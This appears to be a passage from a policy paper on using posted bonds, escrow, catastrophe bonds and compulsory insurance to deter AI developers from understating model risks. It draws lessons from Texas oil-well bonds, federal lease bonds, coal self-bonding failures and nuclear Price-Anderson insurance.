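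Customers mostly reward safety they can notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a developer would gain a substantial advantage if its models stopped inventing facts, but gains no reliable advantage from work on rare catastrophes. It cites press reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release. Caution can also lose a developer customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. However, that dispute was about how customers may use a model, not about a risk report.

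Developers also publish alarming warnings, which suggests that admitting risk doesn't always hurt them. Anthropic's prospectus told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they still bought the shares. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics see such warnings as business strategy. A general warning does a developer little harm, since it applies equally to its rivals and suggests that the product is powerful, but a developer that reports one particular model is too dangerous to release could lose that model. Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model publicly, because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, is therefore better evidence of honesty than the prospectus.

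Calls for a slower pace have usually depended on rivals slowing down too. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In November it acted alone, but adopted a wait of 14 days instead of 60 to 90. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, while Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The short wait suggests that Anthropic thought a longer one would put it at too great a disadvantage while its rivals did not wait.

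A lead may also be worth less than developers hope. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If developers are only a few months apart and customers can switch within days, a 90-day lead may bring only one good quarter. The gain from lying would then be closer to the $0.84 billion in the table than to the $44 billion. But a developer decides whether to lie based on the gain it expects, so one that wrongly expects a lasting lead will be just as tempted as if the lead would last.

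## Posted bonds and escrowed capital

A court may find a risk report false only years after the developer published it, when the developer has spent its cash or gone bankrupt. A developer that posts a bond hands over the money before it releases the model and forfeits it if the report is found to be false. Honest reporting is then at least as profitable as understating the risk if the probability of detection times the bond is at least the gain from understatement. The bond still can't exceed what the developer has or can raise when it reports, but it doesn't depend on what the developer has left at the time of judgment.

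### Bonds for damage and bonds for honesty

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed bonds for companies whose activities might cause environmental damage that nobody can yet estimate well. A company would deposit money in an interest-bearing escrow account, equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. It would get back the bond and part of the interest only if it proved that the damage had not occurred or would not occur. If damage did occur, the money would go towards repairing the environment and compensating the injured.

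In *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, Perrings considered activities without precedent, for which advance research is the only evidence about future harm. Frontier AI models fit this description fairly well. If the regulator initially sets the bond to cover the worst harm anyone conjectures and revises it as evidence arrives, the company has a reason to pay for the research.

No company could post the $16 trillion that a pandemic can cost, but a bond for honest reporting only has to outweigh the gain from lying. If the regulator revises the bond based on the developer's own research, the developer could get a smaller bond by understating its risk. The regulator should instead base the amount on something the developer can't easily misstate, such as its revenue, or reduce it only after independent tests.

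### How the bond would work

Suppose a law required developers to post a bond before each major release. The regulator would need a published formula for the amount, because it can't directly observe how much a developer gains by understating risk. The bond must be large enough to make lying unprofitable on average, or it achieves almost nothing, but any excess ties up an honest developer's money unnecessarily. An independent bank would hold the bond in short-term government debt. It shouldn't hold AI companies' shares, because they would lose value in the same disaster that exposed the lie.

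The law also has to define a breach that a court can establish. A catastrophe alone shouldn't count, since it doesn't prove that the developer lied. It is hard to prove what a developer privately believed, but easier to prove that it left out a test result, deleted records or gave the auditors a different model from the one it sold, so those acts should also count as breaches.

Costanza and Perrings would put the burden of proof on the company. This would help a state that has no inside information, but even an honest developer can't prove what all its researchers privately believed. Suppose a developer gains $20 billion by lying. If the state bears the burden, and the developer loses its bond half the time when it lied and never when it was honest, a $40 billion bond is enough to offset the gain. If moving the burden to the developer raised those chances to 80 percent and 40 percent, honesty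 would reduce its chance of losing the bond by only 40 percentage points, and the bond would have to be $50 billion. The developer should probably bear the burden only on points it can document, such as whether it handed over every test result.

In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) replied to Costanza and Perrings with lessons from research on workers who post bonds and lose them if they shirk. They saw three obstacles: moral hazard, a shortage of cash and legal restrictions. One form of moral hazard is that an employer who keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to accuse a diligent worker, and a regulator that could spend them would face the same temptation. An independent court should therefore decide whether there was a breach, and the money should go to the injured parties or to the general budget.

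Constitutional law may limit how much of a bond the state can keep. In 1998 the US Supreme Court stopped the government from keeping $357,144 in lawfully earned money that a traveller had failed to declare on leaving the country, because the forfeiture was grossly disproportionate to the offence. A bond based on the profit from a lie would be easier to defend, but a developer whose model had hurt nobody would surely still argue that losing it was disproportionate.

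A dispute over $40 billion would last for years. If the penalty is an ordinary fine, the delay helps the developer, which keeps the money and may spend it. A bond prevents this by keeping the money in escrow until the court decides. Holding the money that long hurts an honest developer, so the law should set a date on which the developer gets its bond back unless the state has already started a case.

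### Amount, holding period and cost

Suppose the developer gains $20 billion at the time of release. If it lied, evidence has a 20 percent chance of emerging in each year that it has not yet done so, and a court rules at the end of the holding period. The bond earns 4 percent interest, which stays in escrow, while the developer could have earned 10 percent by investing the money in its business. For a holding period of T years and a detection probability of q, the bond B has to satisfy

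q × B × (1.04/1.10)^T ≥ $20 billion.

| Holding period | Detection probability | Bond needed | Cost to an honest developer, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | $106 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 3 years | 49% | $48 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 5 years | 67% | $39 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 10 years | 89% | $39 billion | $16.9 billion |

A longer holding period gives employees more time to come forward, so at first the bond can be much smaller. Beyond five years, extending the period mostly adds cost, because the developer gives less weight to a loss so far in the future. The three-year bond would tie up about a quarter of the cash that Anthropic had in late November.

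These amounts depend heavily on guesses. Estimates of what a 90-day delay would cost Anthropic range from $0.84 billion to $44 billion, and the three-year bond for gains of that size would be between $2 billion and $107 billion. If evidence of a lie worth $20 billion had a 2 percent chance of emerging each year, the three-year bond would have to be about $400 billion, twice Anthropic's cash.

The developer should forfeit the interest along with the bond. If it received the interest every year, the three-year bond would have to be $55 billion, because the amount at stake would no longer grow. Costanza and Perrings would return only part of the interest even to an innocent company. If the state kept half, it would cost the developer almost $1 billion a year, whether or not it was honest. But the state could spend that money on inspections to raise the probability of detection, which would allow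 a smaller bond.

The table may overstate the cost. Investors demand a 10 percent return because AI companies are risky, but they should accept less on money that sits in government debt. A company with cash it doesn't yet need would lose very little by moving it into escrow. The cost is much more serious for a company that would otherwise have spent the money on computing power, and the cash shortage that Shogren and colleagues describe matters most for such a company.

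They also consider pay that rises over a worker's career, which works like a bond that the worker builds up gradually, because a worker fired for shirking also loses the higher pay to come. A developer could similarly build up a bond from its revenue. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its rate for the third quarter of 2026 and it paid in 10 percent, it would need about seven years to accumulate $48 billion. For most of that time, the bond would be too small to deter a lie worth $20 billion.

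### What a bond can repair

Once money is in escrow, a developer can't pay it out to shareholders, pledge it to a lender or move it to another company. The state doesn't have to search for it or wait behind other creditors in a bankruptcy. Those creditors can usually claim only the developer's right to get the money back, and the developer loses that right if it lied. Boyd reviewed American rules that make potential polluters show they could pay for future damage, and found that the rules significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery, though Boyd thought they could be better.

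A bond can also deter a company that is close to failing from lying. The shareholders in the earlier example prefer a one in ten chance of $20 billion to the $1 billion they would have after an honest report. If the company had posted a $1.2 billion bond while it was still healthy, and would lose it if the gamble failed, the shareholders would have $2.2 billion after an honest report, compared with an expected $2.12 billion from lying. This only works if the company has few debts. If it owes more than it owns, the returned bond goes to its lenders, and the shareholders still have nothing to lose by lying.

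A bond won't deter a developer from lying if the lie is worth more than the developer expects to forfeit. Under the assumptions in the table, the $48 billion bond would not deter a lie worth $30 billion. No bond can deter a lie that nobody could prove. Shogren and colleagues' main example, polluted runoff from farms, raises a similar difficulty because it is hard to show which farm the pollution came from.

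### Guarantees, shares and minimum assets

A developer could supply a guarantee instead of cash. A surety, usually an insurance company, charges the developer a yearly fee and promises to pay the state if the developer breaches the terms. If the surety has to pay, it can then demand the money from the developer. This ties up less cash and protects the state as long as the surety is sound. But the developer loses only what the surety can recover from it, so its reachable assets at that time again limit its incentive to be honest. A careful surety would ask a weak company for collateral, which makes the guarantee more like a cash bond and removes much of the saving. Sureties also seem unlikely to guarantee $48 billion for one developer, when companies can get at most $20 billion of cover by combining several insurance policies.

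A developer could also put newly issued shares in escrow. If a court ruled against the developer, the state would sell the shares, and the existing shareholders would own less of the company. At a market value of $1.75 trillion, about 2.8 percent of Anthropic would be worth $48 billion. If the news of the lie halved the share price, the escrow would need to hold 5.5 percent of the company. After a catastrophe the shares might be worth almost nothing, so this kind of bond works best against lies that employees expose before anyone gets hurt.

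A minimum asset requirement is cheaper for the developer than a bond or escrow, because the developer can keep using the assets in its business and only has to show that it has enough. But the assets can lose value between inspections, and other creditors can claim them in a bankruptcy.

### Companies that should be allowed to operate

Shavell's model in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* assumes that the state can see what people own, but not how careful they are or what they would gain from a dangerous activity. A minimum asset requirement keeps out the poorest people, who have the least to lose and would take the least care, but it doesn't make anyone else more careful.

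An asset requirement keeps out some people who should be allowed to operate, because they would gain more than the cost of their care plus the expected harm. Shavell proves that the best requirement is therefore always below the full harm. People who own almost enough to pay for the harm behave almost as well as those who own enough, so letting a few more of them in does hardly any damage, and some of them have worthwhile projects.

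Requiring insurance can let in companies that a minimum asset requirement would wrongly shut out. Suppose an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident with $100 million of harm, however careful a company is. The expected harm is $10 million, so the third of companies that would gain $15 million from the activity should go ahead, and the rest, which would gain $5 million, should not. Requiring $50 million in assets discourages the companies with small gains, because any that met the requirement would expect to lose at least $5 million. But it also shuts out every company that would gain $15 million and owns less than $50 million. If the law required full insurance instead, the premium would be $10 million. Any company with that much could buy it, and only those with large gains would want to.

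Insurance works less well when insurers can't see how careful their customers are. In another of Shavell's examples, care costs $2.49 million and reduces the chance of the same accident from 15 percent to 10 percent. Half of the companies own $50 million and half own $20 million. Those with $50 million take care because it saves them an expected $2.5 million. Under a modest insurance requirement, the poorer companies buy some cover and operate carelessly. Their expected harm is $15 million, more than any of them gains. The state could drive them out by requiring about $87 million in assets and cover combined, but then the richer companies would have to buy insurance too. After paying the premium, they would have less than $50 million to lose, and care would no longer be worth its cost. In this example, requiring companies to own $50 million in assets works better than any insurance requirement.

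Shavell's model is about individuals. He notes that companies can borrow against future profits to pay an insurance premium, so the cost of insurance need not stop a company from pursuing a worthwhile project. A company could also borrow to post a bond, but it would have to borrow the full amount of the bond.

A flat $48 billion bond would exclude few of the largest companies, but it would shut out Mistral, Cohere and almost every start-up, including those with safe and useful models. The regulator could avoid much of this problem by adjusting the bond to the developer's size, because a small developer usually gains less by lying. If it gained $200 million instead of $20 billion, the three-year bond would be about $0.5 billion. This assumes that its lies are as likely to come to light as a large developer's, which may be optimistic for a company with few employees. A bond meant to cover damage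 couldn't shrink with the company, because a small company's model might do as much harm as a large company's.

### When outside investors lose the money

Unlike a posted bond, a catastrophe bond puts investors' money at risk instead of the developer's. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the collateral pays for the losses. Otherwise, the investors eventually get it back.

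The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money each year and would demand an additional return of four to six times that amount, for a total coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their payments would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is only 4 percent of the $125 billion in damage that Hurricane Katrina caused.

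A catastrophe bond can make a rich developer less careful. Suppose a developer with $200 billion causes $10 billion of harm. It would pay the full amount without a bond, but only half if a $5 billion bond paid first, so the bond gives it less reason to prevent the accident unless extra care also reduces the coupon it pays investors. A developer with $1 billion would lose everything in either case, so its incentive would hardly change, but the victims would receive $6 billion instead of $1 billion. The law could protect the rich developer's incentive by making the developer pay first and using the investors' money only for what it can't pay.

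AI Frontiers relies on the coupon to encourage safety. An index based on independent assessments would set a surcharge for each developer, so safer companies would pay less. Suppose the safest developer pays 10 percent and the riskiest pays 14 percent, each on $100 million of collateral. The difference is $4 million a year, far too little to influence a decision worth $20 billion. On $20 billion of collateral, the difference would be $800 million, which a developer would notice. But a surcharge also rewards a developer for hiding risk from whoever calculates the index. The proposal calls for outside audits, which should help as long as the auditors don't depend on the developer for their evidence.

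The investors may do more to encourage honesty than the surcharge does. People who could lose $500 million have a reason to check a developer's statements, and they might sue if it misled them. The coupon they demand also provides a second estimate of the risk. If investors demand a coupon of three to seven times their expected loss, a 12 percent coupon implies that they expect to lose between 1.7 and 4 percent a year. A developer that had reported a 0.1 percent risk of the same event would need to explain the difference. But if the investors know only what the developer has published, any error in its risk estimate will carry over into the coupon.

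Designers of these bonds also have to decide what triggers a payment. AI Frontiers notes that waiting for a court award would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit, would be faster, but the payment might not match the actual losses. If payment depended on losses across the whole industry, nobody would have to prove whose model was responsible, but every developer would share the cost of one developer's carelessness. None of these triggers penalizes a false report that has not yet led to harm.

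*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted measurable trigger, and predicts that they will appear only after simpler arrangements, such as insurers jointly owned by a group of companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes catastrophe bonds among the ways to cover the largest AI losses, along with special liability rules and government support.

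### Capital requirements for AI developers

Some recent proposals would increase developers' liability without requiring them to set money aside. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. The summary warns that a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer could absorb, but its list of key provisions includes only civil penalties, with no requirement for a bond, insurance or minimum capital. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of catastrophe-bond cover as a condition of a licence, but doesn't specify the amount.

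Legislators could also copy the rules for banks, which have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and a larger part if the loans are riskier. If a regulator required developers to keep 20 percent of their annual revenue in escrow, Anthropic would have to post about $13 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. Under the same assumptions as for the three-year bond, the threat of losing that money would deter lies worth up to about $5.5 billion. Requiring a higher percentage for riskier models, as the bank rules do for riskier loans, would again reward a developer for reporting a lower risk.

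*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes escrow on a much smaller scale, for individual jobs that AI agents do. It compares this to the bonds that builders post and the deposits traders make against possible losses. The customer of a currency-trading agent can often see the same day whether it made the trade correctly, so a breach is much easier to prove than a false estimate of a rare catastrophe.

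## What happened when oil, gas and mining firms had to post bonds

The best evidence on whether bonds change what companies do comes from American oil, gas and coal producers, which have had to post them for decades. Most of these bonds cover clean-up. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it with cement so that it doesn't leak oil or gas or pollute groundwater. If the operator goes out of business first, the well is orphaned and taxpayers usually pay to plug it.

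### The Texas bond requirement

More than 5,000 companies produced oil or gas in Texas in 2001, most with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Many were judgment-proof. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules, usually because the company had closed and had no assets (Boomhower 2015, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*).

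Texas had required bonds since 1991, but a company with a four-year record of compliance could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. In June 2001 the legislature extended the requirement to every producer. A company could post $2 per foot of well depth, or about $6,600 for an average well. Alternatively, it could post a flat $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells, or $250,000 for 100 or more.

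Nearly all producers bought a surety bond instead of handing over cash. A surety typically charged 1 to 2.5 percent of the bond each year, but it could charge 15 percent and demand collateral if a company looked weak or careless. A safe company with five wells might pay $330 a year, and a risky one $2,475.

Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal month depended on when it had first registered. Some companies therefore needed a bond in March 2002 and others not until February 2003, for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses these dates to compare companies that renewed just before and just after the rule took effect, and to compare the output of bonded and unbonded companies in the same month. The estimates below come from the paper's online appendix.

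| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in a year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 percent |
| Output of the smallest 80 percent of companies | Down 5 percent |
| Wells orphaned by departing companies | Down from about 16 a month to about 3 |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down about 23 percent |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69 percent |

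The companies that left were mostly small. Among the smallest fifth, 28 percent left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7 percent left in each year. The companies that left also had 42 percent more rule violations per well than those that stayed. For 22 percent of those that left, plugging all their wells would have cost more than two years' revenue, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those that stayed. Other operators took over most of the departing companies' leases, so most of the production moved to larger and cleaner companies.

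A bond requirement can reduce pollution by driving out bad companies or by making the remaining ones more careful. In Texas it seems to have done both. In the 2015 version of the study, Boomhower estimates that violations per well fell by 19 percent overall and by 16 percent among companies that stayed in business throughout, though these estimates are imprecise. The improvement was confined to small companies. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, notes that violations by large drillers hardly changed.

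These effects are surprisingly large for such small bonds. The state spent an average of about $14,300 to plug a well and clean up the site, more than twice the $6,600 bond. Boomhower roughly estimates the total damage from an orphaned well at $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater. The most likely explanation is that sureties examined each company's finances and safety record before setting a price. A company that no surety would accept at a price it could afford had to leave, no matter how small the bond was.

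The evidence on exits and output is stronger than the evidence on pollution, which rests mainly on comparing the years before and after the law. The fall in blowouts is the least certain result, but it matters most here because a blowout is a rare and very expensive accident, like the one that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 97 percent. The count also depends on operators reporting their own blowouts to the state, as they are required to do. An operator with a bond at stake has more reason to keep quiet about a small blowout, so part of the fall could be due to less honest reporting.

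### Federal minimums from the 1950s and 1960s

The Bureau of Land Management leases federal land to oil and gas companies and holds their bonds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019) that the Bureau held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well in 2018. Cleaning up a well typically cost about $20,000 at the low end and $145,000 at the high end, so an operator about to close could avoid a $20,000 bill by giving up $2,122.

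Most bonds were still at the legal minimum, which the government had set in the 1950s and 1960s and never adjusted for inflation. The minimum for a single lease was $10,000, and adjusting for inflation would have raised it to about $66,000. The minimums also didn't rise with the number of wells a bond covered, and one bond covered 6,654 wells. 99.5 percent of the wells that GAO could match to a bond had bonds too small to pay for even a low-cost clean-up.

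The Bureau's policy was to review every bond at least every five years and raise it if the operator looked risky, but in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 it failed to obtain 84 percent of the increases it proposed. Officials told GAO that it was hard to get more money from companies already in financial difficulty. A regulator may also be reluctant to demand more, since a large increase could bankrupt the company and leave the government responsible for its wells.

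In 2024 the Bureau raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of a company's leases in one state. It also abolished bonds that covered a company's wells nationwide. The table shows the old and new minimums divided by the average number of wells each type of bond covered in 2018.

| Type of bond | Average number of wells | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum under the 2024 rule |
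|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | 10 | $10,000 ($1,000 per well) | $150,000 ($15,000 per well) |
| One state | 49 | $25,000 ($510 per well) | $500,000 ($10,200 per well) |

Even the new minimums would not cover low-cost clean-up of the average number of wells, and they may not last. The Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave companies until June 2027, a year longer than planned, to increase their statewide bonds. In June 2026, the Bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed going back to $10,000 and $25,000, with comments due by August 24. The Bureau argued that large bonds tie up capital and that many small operators can't get them at a reasonable price. It accepted that smaller bonds could weaken the incentive to clean up, but said it could still raise individual bonds after reviewing them. It has tightened those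 reviews since GAO's audit, but under the proposal it would again depend on getting more money from companies that already looked risky.

States have had similar problems. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with the cost of plugging orphaned wells in 13 states and found that the required amounts were too low in 11. Utah and New Mexico have recently updated their rules to make companies set aside enough money (Peltz, 2026, *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells*). Texas, however, was still using its 2002 amounts when GAO checked in 2019. By April 2026 it had more than 12,000 orphaned wells, 37 percent more than a year earlier (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*). The bonds may still deter some companies from abandoning wells, but they don't cover the cost of plugging the wells that are abandoned.

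Companies can also avoid clean-up costs by selling old wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that American wells with low revenue were especially likely to be sold to companies with low revenue. After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar wells that had not changed hands, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. A bond that stays the same when a well is sold does nothing to stop this, because the buyer may have far less to lose than the seller.

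### Coal companies that guaranteed their own bonds

Federal rules base coal bonds on the full estimated cost of restoring the land, so the official amounts were much more realistic than those for oil and gas. But many states allowed self-bonding, in which a company showed the regulator its accounts and promised to pay for the clean-up instead of posting a bond (Associated Press, 2016). The state held no money and had no guarantee from anyone outside the company.

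Three of the largest American coal companies then went bankrupt within nine months: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. All three had borrowed heavily in 2011 to produce more coal for steelmaking because they expected Chinese demand to keep growing, according to Public Citizen's *Alpha, Arch, Peabody Energy* (2016). Together they had $2.2 billion in self-bonds when they filed, according to Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy* (2016). Since they had made similar bets on the same market, their promises to pay for mine cleanup became doubtful at almost the same time.

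Companies had to pass a financial test to self-bond, but they could choose which part of the business took it. In February 2015 the federal mining regulator acknowledged that Peabody and Arch might not pass. The wholly owned subsidiaries that had guaranteed their bonds did pass, and the regulator said in a fact sheet quoted by the Center on Global Energy Policy that this fully complied with the law. Arch and its subsidiary filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. A subsidiary can pass the test even if its survival depends on a parent that is deep in debt.

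Wyoming had accepted $1.69 billion of self-bonds from the three companies. During the bankruptcies they promised the state $269 million, or 16 cents on the dollar:

| Company | Clean-up liability in Wyoming | Amount promised |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $67 million |
| Arch | $486 million | $75 million |
| Peabody | $790 million | $127 million |

Wyoming eventually got better terms from some of them. Arch at first refused to replace its self-bonds, arguing that other guarantees would use up cash it badly needed, but it later agreed so that it could leave bankruptcy. A new company, Contura Energy, took over some of Alpha's more profitable mines and agreed to replace the $411 million of Wyoming self-bonds with bonds backed by assets and banks. Alpha continued to self-bond elsewhere, according to the Sierra Club's *Coal-Country Scam*. Regulators probably succeeded here because the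 companies wanted to keep mining and needed the government's permission.

In August 2016 the federal regulator urged states to stop accepting self-bonds from coal companies until at least 2021, as NRDC reported in *Federal Government Urges State to end “Self-Bonding” for Coal Companies*. The three companies were already bankrupt when it did so. High Country News reported that the industry's rapid decline had surprised regulators.

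### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Every well eventually needs plugging, an inspector can see whether the operator has done it, and regulators have thousands of cost estimates. The detection probability is therefore close to 1, and a bond only slightly larger than the clean-up cost should be enough. A false statement about a rare catastrophe, however, may never come to light, and nobody knows how often developers make one. That is why the bond in the earlier three-year example had to be $48 billion to deter a lie worth $20 billion. Plugging a well also costs little compared with what a good well earns over its life, while a $48 billion bond would tie up much of even a rich developer's cash.

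The Texas results are also harder to apply to AI because the improvement came mainly from small companies. Before the law changed, the smallest companies, which together produced 20 percent of the state's oil and gas, accounted for almost all its orphaned wells and 95 percent of its rule violations, so driving some of them out did a lot of good. The bonds had little visible effect on large companies, which could already pay for their own clean-up. The AI models most likely to cause a catastrophe come mainly from the largest developers, though even those developers couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic.

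Sureties would find it harder to judge AI developers than oil companies. They could check a developer's finances, but they would have no long record of false risk reports on which to base a price. But a surety with $1 billion at stake would have good reason to demand access to test results and to refuse a developer that withheld them. The Texas experience suggests that this kind of screening can help even when the bond is much smaller than the harm, though a developer that passed the screening could still profit from a $20 billion lie.

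The possible under-reporting of blowouts suggests that a developer should lose its bond only for hiding incidents, so that it has a reason to report them. If it lost the bond whenever an incident occurred, it would have a reason to hide incidents.

The failures of bonding seem more likely to carry over to AI than the successes. A regulator that accepted a developer's accounts or market value in place of money would repeat the mistake of self-bonding. AI developers' share prices also depend on the same expectations about future demand for AI, so they could collapse together, as the coal companies' finances did.

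Bonds for AI developers would go out of date much faster than oil and gas bonds did if their amounts were fixed in dollars. Inflation took about sixty years to remove 85 percent of the real value of the federal lease bond. Anthropic's value rose so quickly that a bond fixed in early 2025 would have shrunk by 97 percent relative to the company's value by November 2026. A formula based on revenue would adjust automatically, as long as the law also required developers to add the money without waiting for a review. The regulator should collect the money while investors are still eager to fund developers, since the Bureau of Land Management had the most trouble getting larger bonds from companies that were already short of cash.

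## Pooled liability, insurance mandates and charges made before any disaster

A developer with $50 billion can't post a $100 billion bond. But an insurer or a group of rivals could promise to pay what the developer can't, and the state could charge the developer for its risk while it still has money. The people who proposed these arrangements mostly wanted developers to be more careful and victims to be paid. Honest reporting is a separate aim, and a charge that rises with a developer's risk can give it one more reason to hide that risk.

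### When required insurance makes a company careful

The company in the earlier example has $2.5 billion and might cause $10 billion of harm. The table compares what it does without insurance with what it would do if the law required it to buy insurance at a premium equal to the expected claims.

| Insurance | Spending on care | Probability of an accident | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
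| None | $40 million | 2% | $90 million |
| Full cover from an insurer that can see how careful the company is | $90 million | 1% | $190 million |
| Full cover from an insurer that can't see this | Nothing | 10% | $1 billion |
| Cover only for harm above $2.5 billion, from an insurer that can't see this | $40 million | 2% | $240 million |

Full cover produces efficient care only if the premium falls when the company is more careful, because otherwise the company pays for care and saves nothing. In the last row, the company still pays the first $2.5 billion itself, so it is as careful as it was without insurance. But it now bears the whole expected harm, so it would turn down a project worth $150 million that it would have accepted before.

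Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout replies in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that premiums based on a developer's size and customers would still discourage developers from doing too much risky activity, as in the last row. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when a client's staff can log in with only a password.

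Nuclear insurers provide the most encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurers that pool their money, inspects each plant and charges more for poor engineering. A 1981 study used premiums to calculate that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Reactors change slowly, but Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so records of past claims soon go out of date. They want insurers to set prices partly from tests of the systems themselves.

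### The nuclear model and its limits

Utilities in the 1950s were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the operators' liability and required them to carry insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts.

| Source of money | Amount | When operators pay |
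|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for each site | $500 million | Premiums every year |
| Assessment on all 95 reactors in the pool | Up to about $158 million each, or $15 billion in total | After an accident that costs more than $500 million |
| Surcharge on the same reactors | Up to about $7.9 million each, or $0.75 billion in total | If a court finds that claims may exceed the first two amounts |

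Together these provide a little over $16 billion. If that runs out, Congress has to decide whether to provide more. Insurance for a site costs an average of $1.5 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the cover. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, roughly half the private cover then available.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a similar system for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable, and victims could not sue anyone else. One accident then couldn't lead to claims on the policies of the developer, its customers and its suppliers all at once, so insurers could offer the developer more cover. Trout would also cap the liability to keep premiums affordable. The cap should be well above what a developer could pay, so that with compulsory insurance more money would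 be at stake than under ordinary liability.

Trout suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. That figure is out of date, because Anthropic now has about $200 billion in cash and Alphabet has more than $400 billion in net assets. A $200 billion cap could therefore reduce what the richest developers would have to pay.

Trout thinks far less insurance is available. The 2025 article proposes that a few frontier developers carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including the biological, nuclear and infrastructure disasters that ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because then no outsider would check the risk. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer several hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but the market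 to fail much beyond $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make commercial insurers provide joint cover if the developers didn't form one.

Even at a premium of 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million, little more than a day's revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The insurer would lose the same $2 billion whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $100 billion. Its interest in safety is therefore limited in the same way as a poor company's, unless the precautions that prevent the smaller disaster also prevent the larger one. Trout and colleagues think that by cooperating, insurers could provide billions of dollars in cover by 2030.

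The insurer's inspections probably matter more for honest reporting than its money. A developer that reports a 1 percent risk instead of 0.1 percent adds $18 million to the expected claims on a $2 billion policy, which gives it a small extra reason to lie. An insurer with $2 billion at stake has a much larger reason to find out the truth. But its findings will help the regulator only if the law requires the insurer to share them. Trout notes that critics have caught insurers helping clients avoid liability by hiding information. Hiding information is more tempting under negligence, because a worrying memo can lose the client its case.

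The law also has to deal with developers that lie to their insurers. An insurer can normally cancel a policy that a customer obtained by hiding an important fact, but then the victims would lose their compensation. If the insurer instead had to pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer, the insurer would be in the same position as a surety.

### Making other developers pay the shortfall

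Friedman would make the whole industry responsible for what one developer can't pay, as American states do with insurance companies. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state pay its customers' claims through a guaranty association.

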